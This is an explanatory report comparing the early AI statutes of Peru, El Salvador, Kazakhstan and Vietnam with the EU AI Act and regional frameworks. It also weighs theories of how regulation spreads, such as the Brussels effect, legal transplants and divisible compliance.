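# Early national AI laws in the Global South and regulatory fragmentation

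## National AI laws, regional frameworks and the question between them

A handful of countries in Latin America and Asia have passed laws specifically on artificial intelligence, starting with Peru in 2023. El Salvador followed in February 2025, Kazakhstan in November 2025 and Vietnam in December 2025. At the end of 2026, the African Union (AU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, still had only soft law on AI, meaning guidance, principles and strategies that carry no legal penalty.

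Many more governments have AI bills before their parliaments, and a good number of these resemble the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It is not yet clear how national laws and regional frameworks will fit together. Early national laws might set a pattern that regional frameworks later adopt, diverge from whatever the region agrees, or merely reproduce the European design in new places. A developer who sells one system in ten countries could face regulatory fragmentation, in which each country sets different duties for the same system and meeting one law does not satisfy the others. The outcome also matters to regulators with few staff and to anyone who hopes that safety rules will spread beyond the few jurisdictions that now have them.

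### What counts as an early AI law

An AI law here means a binding statute with AI as its main subject. This excludes national strategies, ethics codes and AI clauses in wider statutes, which are common. Vietnam's 2025 Law on Digital Technology Industry contained such clauses, but the country's AI law replaced them a few months later. Countries without an AI law can still have laws that apply to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America*, which compares proposals in six countries, found that all six already have data-protection statutes, most of which restrict decisions made by automated processing alone.

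Laws can be binding to different degrees. Peru's statute has five short articles, which list principles and name a supervising authority but contain no penalties, so it required very little of companies for its first two years. It still counts as binding because the legislature passed it and because the more detailed regulation that followed is based on it.

A national AI law is "early" if it takes effect before its region has binding AI rules, so a statute passed in 2027 could still qualify.

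"Global South" is looser than either term. It roughly covers Africa, Latin America and developing Asia, and scholars of these countries often choose another label. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines a "Global Majority" by economic marginalisation and racialisation as well as geography. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) groups states by whether they host a developer of the most advanced models, since a test of economic advancement would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, where drafters are proposing some of the most demanding duties in the sample. Kazakhstan, a post-Soviet state with large oil revenues, is a borderline case in most such groupings. It belongs here because, like the others, it regulates systems built mostly by companies elsewhere.

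### The laws enacted so far

Official texts establish most of the dates. For Peru, these are the Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) and its implementing regulation, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025). Congress gave the executive ninety working days to write the regulation, but the executive took more than two years. The regulation came into force ninety working days after publication, on 22 January 2026 by the count in the law firm Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Deadlines for different sectors and public bodies are spread over the following years.

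El Salvador's law created a national AI agency, the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, whose *Resolución No. 0001/2025* (2025) records the dates of the decree that established it. The legislature has already amended that decree once, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect sixty days after its first official publication. *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), from the accounting firm PwC, gives the effective date as 18 January 2026. The Vietnamese government's news portal, VGP, has published a full English translation of Vietnam's law as *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

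| Country | Instrument | Adopted | In force | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law 31814 | Signed 4 July 2023, published 5 July | The day after publication, the constitutional default | Congreso de la República |
| Peru | Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM (regulation under Law 31814) | Published 9 September 2025 | 22 January 2026, with phased deadlines | Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros; Osterling |
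| El Salvador | Legislative Decree 234 | 26 February 2025, published 3 March | 2025; the constitution requires at least eight days after publication | Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial |
| Kazakhstan | Law 230-VIII | Signed 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | Republic of Kazakhstan; PwC |
| Vietnam | Law 134/2025/QH15 | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026; systems already in use have until 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance | VGP |

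These four are probably not a complete list, because the standard counts of AI legislation leave out countries outside the G20, and none of the four countries in the table is a member. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Stanford AI Index tracks only bills passed by G20 states, and the monthly survey by Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* has the same limit. Its August 2026 edition lists a Saudi research centre and a Turkish action plan, neither of which is a statute, but does not cover the smaller Gulf states or any of Central Asia.

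Africa is better documented. Okolo and Raji describe stand-alone AI legislation there as at an early stage and report that thirteen countries had strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July 2026, still place Kenya and Nigeria at the drafting stage. An African statute passed since then, or a Gulf or Central Asian one that the surveys missed, would lengthen the table but would not change what has to be explained.

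### The EU AI Act and its current timetable

The text most often used as a template is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It is risk-based, sorting AI systems into tiers by potential harm and placing heavier duties on the higher tiers. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes four tiers in *Risk levels*. The Act bans a few practices outright and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applications or assess welfare claims. Systems in the third tier have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act requires little or nothing of the many systems in the lowest tier, such as spam filters and video games.

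An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and credit. Annex I lists products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, and an AI component that performs a safety function in one of them can also be high-risk. Most of the obligations fall on the provider, which builds or markets the system. The provider must manage risks across the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment (a check, by the provider or an outside body, that the system meets the requirements) before anyone uses the system. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer obligations. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs.

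The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, because its tiers depend on what a system is for and these models have no single purpose. It defines them partly as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

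The Act caps fines at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities misleading information. The higher figure in each pair applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. Providers of general-purpose models face the €15 million or 3 per cent cap. The European Commission describes the Act as covering anyone, inside or outside the EU, who places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. A software firm in Lima with customers in Madrid may therefore be subject to the Act regardless of Peruvian law.

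In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products. According to its preamble, the rules were postponed because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies needed for compliance. Some papers from 2026 still give the older dates. The schedule below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

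| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, of the prohibitions and of the general-purpose rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
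| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

With the postponement, the European rules for Annex III uses will apply twenty-one months after Vietnam's matching duties for new high-risk systems, which took legal effect on 1 March 2026. Some of that lead may be only formal, because the Vietnamese law leaves the list of high-risk systems to the prime minister and much of the detail to government decrees. Even so, a country that models its rules on the high-risk chapter of the EU Act is copying provisions that nobody in Europe has yet had to enforce.

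### What the regional bodies can and cannot enact

The EU can change the law in all 27 member states with a single measure. The Omnibus is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. A regulation applies directly to companies and citizens without a national statute. It also binds governments that were outvoted in the Council, and the Court of Justice makes the final ruling on what the text means. None of the other three organisations has this combination of powers.

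On paper, the African Union comes closest to having the power to make binding rules. Under its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, the assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and its rules of procedure recognise "regulations" and "directives" that bind member states. These bind only the states, so companies have no obligations under them until their national governments act. The Pan-African Parliament has only a consultative role. Firm obligations usually come from treaties that each state must ratify, which is slow. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, needed fifteen ratifications and took effect in 2023. Okolo and Raji class the AU's 2024 AI strategy as non-binding guidance that could help prepare for a binding instrument.

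ASEAN makes decisions by consultation and consensus under its 2007 Charter, which also commits members to stay out of one another's internal affairs. It has no legislature and no court where a regulator could sue a company. Its members can sign treaties with one another, but each must carry them out through its own law.

Mercosur's organs adopt binding norms by consensus under the 1994 Protocol of Ouro Preto. If a norm requires a change in domestic law, every member has to make that change before the norm takes effect in any of them.

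Of the four countries with early laws, only Vietnam is a full member of any of these organisations. Peru is an associate of Mercosur and a full member of the Andean Community, a smaller bloc whose decisions can apply directly in national law. El Salvador belongs to the Central American Integration System and Kazakhstan to the Eurasian Economic Union. Vietnam and ASEAN therefore offer the only direct test of whether an early law shapes its own region's framework. Peru and El Salvador can influence Mercosur only from outside, for instance if legislators in Brazil or Argentina borrow from their laws. In Africa the continental strategy came first, and the large national bills have yet to pass.

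### Three possible relations and how to recognise them

The first possibility is that a national law shapes the regional text. The regional text would have to come later, though timing alone proves little. It should also contain something peculiar to the national law, such as an unusual category, a reporting channel or a turn of phrase. Drafting records that cite the law, or officials from that country leading the drafting group, would strengthen the case considerably. ASEAN published its guide on AI governance in 2024, before Vietnam legislated, so any Vietnamese influence would have to appear in later ASEAN documents.

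Divergence is hard to identify when a regional text is not binding, because a national law can differ from it without breaching it, and many differences are harmless. A country may cover a subject that the regional guide omits, or ask for more of the same thing, and a company that meets the stricter rule satisfies both. Rules are fragmented when one product cannot meet two duties in the same form. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, for example, both require machine-readable marks on AI-generated images and video. One mark will work in both markets if their governments accept a common technical format, but if each prescribes its own, companies will need separate engineering even though the two laws are worded almost alike. Conflicts of this kind may lie in the implementing decrees, where a comparison of statutes would miss them.

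The remaining possibility is a legal transplant, a rule copied from another legal system. When the source is the EU, scholars speak of the Brussels effect, which is *de jure* when other states write EU rules into their law and *de facto* when companies voluntarily apply those rules everywhere. Shared vocabulary is the most obvious sign of EU influence, but also the most likely to mislead. Vietnam's law and Peru's 2025 regulation both define an AI system much as the EU Act does, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. But the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, uses nearly the same definition, and EU legislators aligned theirs with it. Peru's 2023 statute more clearly took its definition from the OECD rather than the EU, since it follows the OECD's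 2019 wording almost phrase for phrase and was in force a year before the EU adopted its Act.

Better evidence of borrowing comes from features that began with the EU. Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI", as a regulatory concept, to the EU Act, so a statute that regulates such models under that name has very likely borrowed it. An annex that lists high-risk uses in the same order would also be good evidence, as would a provision that refers to an institution the country does not have. Explanatory notes that cite the EU text are the best evidence. Resemblance can also be superficial. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm advising companies on Vietnam's statute, finds many terms similar to those of the EU Act but also many discrepancies.

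More than one of these relations can hold at once. A law may take its risk tiers from Europe while its implementing decrees conflict with neighbouring countries' laws. Regional texts can borrow too. Okolo and Raji note that the AU strategy shares some language with the EU Act, although its risk categories differ and include harm to the environment and to African values. A future African statute might therefore resemble the strategy only because both drew on a European source. Checking whether one influenced the other requires reading all three texts in date order and looking for what the national and regional documents share that the European one lacks.

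## Theory: why one country's rules spread to others

Scholars developed most theories of regulatory spread to explain how large, rich markets influence other countries' rules. Peru and Vietnam are usually among the countries influenced. The theories predict whether such countries will copy European rules and whether other countries will copy the rules they write.

### The market argument

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded the argument in a 2020 book. Her central claim is that once a firm has changed its product to satisfy the EU, it may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere, even where local law requires less.

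*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out the five conditions in Bradford's argument. The market must be large enough that firms want to be in it. The regulator must be able to design and impose rules. The rules must be stringent, so that a firm that meets them will probably meet everyone else's too. Their target must be inelastic, meaning that regulation does not greatly reduce demand or drive the activity elsewhere. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, meaning that the firm cannot sensibly make one version for Europe and another for the rest of the world, for technical or economic reasons.

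These business decisions can lead to new legislation. A multinational that already meets the European standard is at a disadvantage against local rivals that do not, so it has a reason to lobby other governments to adopt the same rules.

A regulator outside Europe could also spread its rules this way, but market size is a serious obstacle for a small country. If El Salvador demanded an expensive change to a product, a foreign provider could stop selling there. Under Bradford's theory, a small country therefore gains no advantage by legislating first, because firms will not apply its rules abroad and may withhold some products if its requirements are unusual. Firms would find it harder to leave a regional market with one binding rule, but ASEAN and the African Union cannot readily create such a market.

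In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They asked at what point in development a European version would have to separate from the ordinary one. Keeping two versions is cheaper when they separate later. A rule on representative training data affects development early, so two versions may require two datasets and two trained models. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves affects only the last stage, when a provider can add a line of text for European users.

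On this basis they expected companies to apply the European rules worldwide for some high-risk systems. They were most confident about medical devices, because manufacturers tend to make one device for the world and repeating safety studies for a second version would be expensive. They thought the effect was unlikely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are already regional. The draft's high-risk category covered an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, so even a strong effect in that category would leave most systems unaffected.

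Their forecast has not really been tested, because the high-risk rules for medical devices now apply only from August 2028. One conditional prediction looks better. They thought the Act might influence general-purpose models if legislators added duties for them, and legislators later added such duties.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the same year, predicted a narrower effect. It separated AI built into international platforms from AI built for particular clients. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from a network of users that crosses borders, so LinkedIn would struggle to run them under different rules in different places. A company that builds separate hiring models for each client and language can do this without that difficulty. It might keep useful logs everywhere but pay for human oversight and careful data cleaning only in Europe.

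### Four effects under one name

Disagreement about the Brussels effect is partly about what the term covers. Siegmann and Anderljung use it for any spread of rules from the EU, whatever the cause. Brookings reserves it for cases where the pull of the European market causes the spread, and excludes governments that are merely inspired by the Act. A Chilean or Vietnamese statute could therefore count as evidence for the effect under the first definition but not the second.

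Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four effects:

- Extraterritorial application, where EU law itself binds a company abroad.
- Legislative emulation, where another country's parliament writes significant parts of the EU law into its own.
- Corporate adoption, where companies extend the EU rule to their operations elsewhere without any legal duty to do so. This is Bradford's main meaning.
- Adoption through international agreements and technical standards, which other countries then put into national law.

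Evidence that rules spread through one of these mechanisms is not evidence that they spread through another. A software company in Hanoi may follow the AI Act because it has customers in Germany, but that doesn't show where Vietnam's legislators got their text. Greenleaf also holds that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entered other countries' statutes through emulation rather than the corporate mechanism Bradford describes.

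Influence through international agreements is the hardest to trace because it can run in both directions, as it did with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

### Why governments copy

Political scientists commonly distinguish four mechanisms by which policies spread between states: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. In coercion, a stronger state or a lender attaches conditions to something a weaker state needs, such as trade access or a loan. In competition, governments adjust their rules to keep trade and investment that might otherwise go to a rival. Competition can lead to stricter laws if exporters need to satisfy European buyers, or weaker laws if a government hopes to attract data centres.

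In learning, a government looks at what a law achieved elsewhere and adopts it if the results seem good. In emulation, a government copies a model without needing evidence of its results, because the model has prestige or respected peers have adopted it. Siegmann and Anderljung include both in their "blueprint channel", which covers imitation before the results are known and learning afterwards.

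Learning and emulation are easier to tell apart for the AI Act than for most laws. Its high-risk rules for sensitive uses do not apply until December 2027, so no government can yet have learned from their results. Countries that have already copied those rules may have been emulating the EU or preparing for trade with it. They could also have learned from the arguments made while the Act was being drafted.

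An early legislator is more likely to spread its rules through learning and emulation than through the market. A small country can persuade others if its law visibly works, though this requires a regulator that takes decisions and publishes them. It can also benefit from being similar to its neighbours. Peru's statute is in Spanish and belongs to a legal tradition that most of its neighbours share, so they can borrow from it more easily than from a European regulation of 113 articles.

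According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the jurisdictions most likely to copy Europe are those that are smaller than the United States and China, need compatibility with EU rules, and have no large domestic AI companies to oppose them. That description fits much of the Global South. Almada identifies friction and resistance as two things that could still prevent copying. Friction arises when a country may want the European rules but lacks the technical and legal expertise to apply them. Resistance can come from businesses that find the rules burdensome or from legislators who want a national solution.

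Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, makes a related distinction between countries that import AI and those that hope to build it. Importers may accept European evaluations and paperwork because doing so is cheap. A country with industrial ambitions may pay more for its own system so that it can train local evaluators. On this view, divergence can be a deliberate investment rather than a failure to coordinate.

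### What happens to copied law

Copying a law is much easier than reproducing the conditions in which it works. The economists Daniel Berkowitz and Jean-François Richard and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor described a "transplant effect" in 2003, after comparing legal systems in 49 countries. Countries that adapted foreign law to local conditions, or whose people already knew its basic principles, had more effective legal institutions than countries where neither was true. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law came from France, England or Germany.

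Judges must interpret a borrowed law, officials must apply it, and people must have some reason to invoke it. If they do not understand the law, or if it depends on bodies that do not exist, they will avoid it or use it badly.

Conformity assessment works as intended only if a country has technical standards, competent assessors and an authority that can remove non-compliant systems from the market. Even the EU did not have all of these ready on time. A country that copies the requirement without them may leave honest providers unable to show compliance, while dishonest ones declare compliance without being checked. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada sees the Act's reliance on specifically European institutions and political compromises as an obstacle to its spread.

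The transplant effect therefore predicts that countries can adopt similar laws but apply them differently, and that a short law suited to a country's existing administration may achieve more than a complete copy of a foreign one. However, the 2003 findings concern whole legal systems, many of them received through conquest or colonisation, so applying them to a single technology statute that a country chose freely is an analogy.

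A harsher diagnosis is "isomorphic mimicry", a term the development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use for states that adopt the outward form of a successful institution without its function. The analogy is from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection from having the colours of a venomous one. A government can gain legitimacy, or a lender's approval, from having a law and an agency, because outsiders can see these more easily than performance.

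Mimicry differs from the transplant effect in its incentives. Legislators may sincerely want a transplanted law to work and find that it does not. Under mimicry, the government already has its reward, so it has little reason to pay for inspectors.

Measures of AI governance can encourage this. Schwab and colleagues scored jurisdictions partly on their AI institutions. An announced regulator earned five points out of ten and an established one eight, while pending legislation earned four and adopted legislation six. Only laws in full enforcement earned full marks. The scores were used only to choose the study's sample, but a public ranking built the same way would give a government points well before its regulator had decided a case.

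A low number of cases does not prove mimicry. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, more than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, although it had not led to significant litigation even within the EU. Companies might have complied without being sued, or the directive might have mattered little anywhere. New agencies also need time to hire people and write procedures. Mimicry becomes the better explanation if years pass without a budget, an inspection or a decision.

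### Experimentalism and the side-effect

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) objects to the view that Europe makes the rules and everyone else adopts them. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", in which independent governments face a common problem, none of them knows the best solution, and no central authority sets the rules. The governments watch one another, copy selectively and revise what they have done. Crum treats experimentalist governance and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum.

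Crum's case rests partly on the market for AI. Internet platforms become more useful as more people join them, which favours a few global companies. AI applications often work more like plug-ins, and a customer can replace one model with another. He expects a more fragmented market in which providers tailor their products, including AI in cars and medical technology, to each country.

Siegmann and Anderljung disagree with him here, since medical devices are their leading example of a product that firms will not sell in different versions for different markets. Whether firms do so probably depends on the change required. Tesla once restricted its driver-assistance software in Europe through an update and left its other cars unchanged. A manufacturer that had to repeat clinical studies for each market could not adapt its products as cheaply.

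Crum also thinks the text of the AI Act makes it unlikely that other countries will copy it whole, though they may copy its prohibitions. Apart from those prohibitions and a few transparency and registration duties, the Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the substance to later standards. It also combines two different designs, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and a central AI Office supervising general-purpose models.

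However, a parliament can copy procedural rules quite easily. Applying them is harder, so this part of Crum's argument predicts weak implementation better than it predicts original drafting. The EU's 2026 amendments fit his description of an unfinished law. But the EU's stated reasons for them were delays at home, not lessons from abroad, so they are weak evidence for mutual learning, the more distinctive part of his theory. A European rule that another country had tried first would be better evidence.

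Experimentalism is the most encouraging of these theories for countries that legislate early. Peru or Vietnam could influence others by giving them a case to learn from, and a failed provision might be as useful to neighbouring countries as a successful one.

Almada and Anca Radu raise a different objection. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, and it modelled the AI Act on product-safety law. As Crum summarises their argument, this model cannot fully deliver the protection of rights that the Act promises, so the Act's success abroad would spread this weakness too. They call this the "Brussels side-effect". A safety check is better suited to a machine that might injure its operator than to a gradual loss of privacy through many minor uses of AI.

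Most national parliaments do not have the EU's limits on their powers. If they copy the Act closely, they may adopt a compromise they had no constitutional need to make. They can also add to the Act. Almada describes Brazil's bill as trying to strengthen the protection of rights in a framework inspired by the Act. The side-effect is thus a risk of uncritical copying, and an early law that departs from Europe's approach may be better for that reason.

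### Can companies divide compliance by country?

The most specific challenge to the Brussels effect for AI, made by Christoph in April 2026 and summarised by Schwab and colleagues, concerns non-divisibility. Firms rebuilt their data storage and processing systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had no good reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. With AI, however, a provider can keep the same trained model in every market while giving European customers the full set of risk assessments and disclosures and other customers only what their law requires.

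A firm that wants to minimise its costs keeps one version when the extra cost of keeping separate versions (F) is greater than the cost of extending the strict version to the rest of the world (K). The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| What the firm must change | F | K | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 10 | 3 | One strict version everywhere, which saves 7 |
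| Documentation file | 0.5 | 3 | Separate files, which saves 2.5 |

The European rule spreads to other countries in the first case but not in the second, although K is the same in both.

Both costs can change. If foreign buyers treat European compliance as a sign of quality, the extra sales reduce K. Laws that require companies to store data within a country reduce F, because firms that obey them already run separate systems. Siegmann and Anderljung mention such laws in China, India and Indonesia. A government that passes such a law may therefore make European AI rules less likely to reach its citizens through the market.

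The number of national laws also matters. If ten countries each require their own documentation, at 0.5 per file, separate files cost 5 in total, while a single European-grade file costs 3. The single file is cheaper whenever more than six countries require documentation, provided that all the regulators accept it. If each insists on its own form, the firm still pays 5, and regulation is fragmented without any gain in safety.

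Christoph proposes a common format for the reports in which providers evaluate their most capable models. Each report would list the version tested, the evaluators' access and methods, and the hazards they considered. A regulator in another country could then decide whether the evidence met its own threshold without ordering a second test. Early legislators could get much of the benefit just by accepting reports in that format.

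Schwab and colleagues credit Iradukunda, who wrote about AI safety in the Global South for the ILINA Program in October 2025, with a reply to the divisibility argument. The reply concerns the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter sets out practices for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Iradukunda argues that these measures apply to the model itself, not to a particular product built on it, and that customising them for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

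Christoph partly agrees, since he makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models. He thinks rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to such a model, and that the EU could influence practice if it specifies those rules early enough. The remaining dispute is about how much of the safety work is done inside the model. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the refusals apply in every country where the model is used. A filter that screens requests before they reach the model is easier to switch off in one country.

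One country's rules can make a model safer abroad without giving other governments information about it. A developer may test a model once and improve it for everyone, yet have to report the results only to the European authorities. A country without its own law could then benefit from the improvement but have no right to see the findings or hear about a later failure. An early legislator might gain more by securing a right to that information than by repeating the European duty to test.

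### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Prediction for an early national law | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels effect through markets | Companies bring European standards in; a small country's own rules do not spread this way | Firms keep weaker versions outside Europe, or change global products to suit a small market |
| Coercion and competition | The law follows the demands of lenders, trading partners and investors | Close copying where none of these had a stake |
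| Learning | Others copy the law after seeing good results | Copying before there are any results |
| Emulation | Others copy prestigious or culturally close models, even without results | Drafters choose provisions on evidence, whatever their origin |
| Transplant effect | Borrowed rules work poorly unless the country adapts them | An unadapted copy that officials and courts use effectively |
| Isomorphic mimicry | A law and an agency appear, but little enforcement follows | Adequate budgets, inspections and decisions |
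| Experimentalism | Countries borrow selectively and revise; the EU learns from them too | Wholesale copying in one direction |
| Brussels side-effect | Close copies inherit the weak protection of rights in a product-safety law | Borrowers add effective rights and remedies |
| Divisible compliance | Paperwork differs by country, while changes to the model travel | Firms provide full European documentation everywhere without a legal duty |

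Theory cannot determine the real values of F and K, which depend on engineering and on what regulators will accept. It also cannot show why one law resembles another, because coercion, emulation and mimicry can all produce a near-copy of the AI Act. Only drafting records and later enforcement would distinguish them. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that two governments may also write similar rules independently because they face the same problem.

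These theories also deal mainly with states and companies, with little on regional bodies that act by consensus. Several of Vietnam's neighbours could come to favour its approach without ASEAN's common text changing.

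## Comparing the texts: four enacted laws against the EU AI Act

Of the four early laws, Vietnam's is the closest to the EU AI Act, but its list of high-risk systems has little in common with the EU's. Kazakhstan's law reproduces several EU clauses almost word for word but fits them into an older domestic system for classifying information technology. Peru passed a short statute before the EU had finished its Act and added EU-style detail by regulation two years later. El Salvador wrote its law mainly to attract technology companies and took little from Europe.

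The English versions of the Vietnamese and Kazakh laws are unofficial, so a phrase that matches the EU AI Act may be the translator's choice. Matches in structure, order and exceptions are better evidence of borrowing.

### Vietnam's tiers and duties

The Vietnamese law, in VGP's translation, has three risk tiers. A high-risk system can significantly harm life, health, legal rights, public interests or national security. A medium-risk system can confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or its output. Everything else is low-risk. The medium tier matches the EU's transparency tier, and a separate article on prohibited acts serves the same purpose as the EU's top tier.

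In Vietnam, providers classify their own systems before putting them into use. For medium- and high-risk systems, they must also prepare a dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. The EU requires registration of many high-risk systems, but a company doesn't have to file anything there for a chatbot covered only by the transparency rules. The same chatbot probably needs a dossier and a notification in Vietnam.

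Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, makes this less burdensome than it sounds. *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a note by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, explains that a provider declares its own classification and automatically receives an identification code. Internal tools, office software and technical editing programs may fall outside both tiers. The decree also recognises equivalent international documentation standards, and a data-protection impact assessment can replace the dossier. Such recognition could let a company reuse the same documentation in several countries.

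Vietnam's law defines provider and deployer much as the EU AI Act does, and adds a third role, the developer, who designs or trains a system and controls its methods, data or parameters. If a Hanoi start-up trains a diagnostic tool that a hospital supplier sells under its own brand, the supplier is the provider under both laws. Under Vietnam's law, the start-up also has duties if the tool causes a serious incident.

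Vietnam's law gives providers of high-risk systems duties similar to those in the EU AI Act, covering risk management, data quality, documentation, logs and human oversight, but its provisions are shorter and less strict. For example, providers need to ensure data quality only "within technical capacity", and they do not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters when they account for a system. That protection may be weaker than it looks, because inspectors can demand training data. Another article requires state agencies to keep secret any source code they receive, which suggests that they may sometimes obtain it.

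The labelling rules contain the clearest borrowing. The EU and Vietnamese laws both require providers to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to put machine-readable marks on synthetic media. Both also make an exception for creative works. In the EU, the disclosure of a deepfake in such a work must not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". In Vietnam, the label must not "obstruct the display, performance, or enjoyment of the work". Two legislatures are unlikely to have come up with such a specific exception independently. Vietnam's rule on marks is narrower because it omits generated text, which the EU rule covers along with audio, images and video. Vietnamese deployers must still notify the public about AI-generated text that could mislead people about real persons or events.

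### What counts as high-risk in Vietnam

The statute left its most important detail, the list of high-risk AI systems, to the prime minister. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology announced his list, Decision 33, in July in *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and it took effect on 15 August. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 systems: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in judicial proceedings.

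These sectors only partly overlap with the EU's Annex III. Annex III lists hiring, welfare benefits, policing and border control, which have no heading on the Vietnamese list. Two-thirds of the Vietnamese entries concern transport, whereas the EU Act largely leaves vehicles, railways and aircraft to separate safety laws. Annex III also has no category like the Vietnamese entries on ethnic and religious affairs, which cover systems that verify information about ethnicity or religion, or that decide applications without an official's review.

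The two lists set different limits even where they cover the same subject. Suppose a lender uses AI to score loan applicants and a credit officer approves every loan. In the EU, scoring a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whether or not an officer makes the final decision. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary, the Vietnamese entry covers scoring and automated lending "without independent approval by credit officers", so this lender's system seems to fall outside it.

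It is less clear what happens to a system that is not on the list but could still do serious harm, such as a tool that rejects job applicants. Rahmat Lim & Partners stress that a system in one of the six sectors must match a description in the appendix. Viet An Law, a Vietnamese firm, sets out general criteria alongside the list, including the degree of automation and the capacity for human supervision, so a cautious provider would check both the list and the criteria.

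Decision 33 also specifies the conformity-assessment route for each system. As in the EU, some systems need certification by an outside body, while providers can assess others themselves. In June 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins still listed the assessment methods as missing.

The decision also changes the timetable. Listed systems already running on 15 August 2026 must comply by the statute's deadlines for existing systems, in March or September 2027 depending on the sector. Systems launched in the following six months have until 1 March 2027. No provider of a listed system therefore had to meet the high-risk duties during 2026, and Vietnam's lead over the EU's Annex III rules is about nine months, rather than the twenty-one months under the statute alone. Vietnam is still stricter on existing systems because it gives them a deadline, while the EU Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the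 market unless their design changes significantly.

### Foreign providers, fines and state support

Vietnam's law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities "in Viet Nam". A foreign provider of any high-risk system needs a legal contact point there. If the system requires outside certification, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative. The EU is stricter and requires an authorised representative from every provider of high-risk systems based outside the Union.

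The EU Act also applies to foreign companies when the output of their AI systems is used in the Union. An October 2025 draft of the Vietnamese law, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), similarly covered activities that affect users in Vietnam, but the final text does not contain that wording. A company in Singapore that serves Vietnamese customers only over the internet cannot be sure whether the law applies to it, and Tilleke & Gibbins note that Decree 142 does not settle how the representation rule applies to cross-border services.

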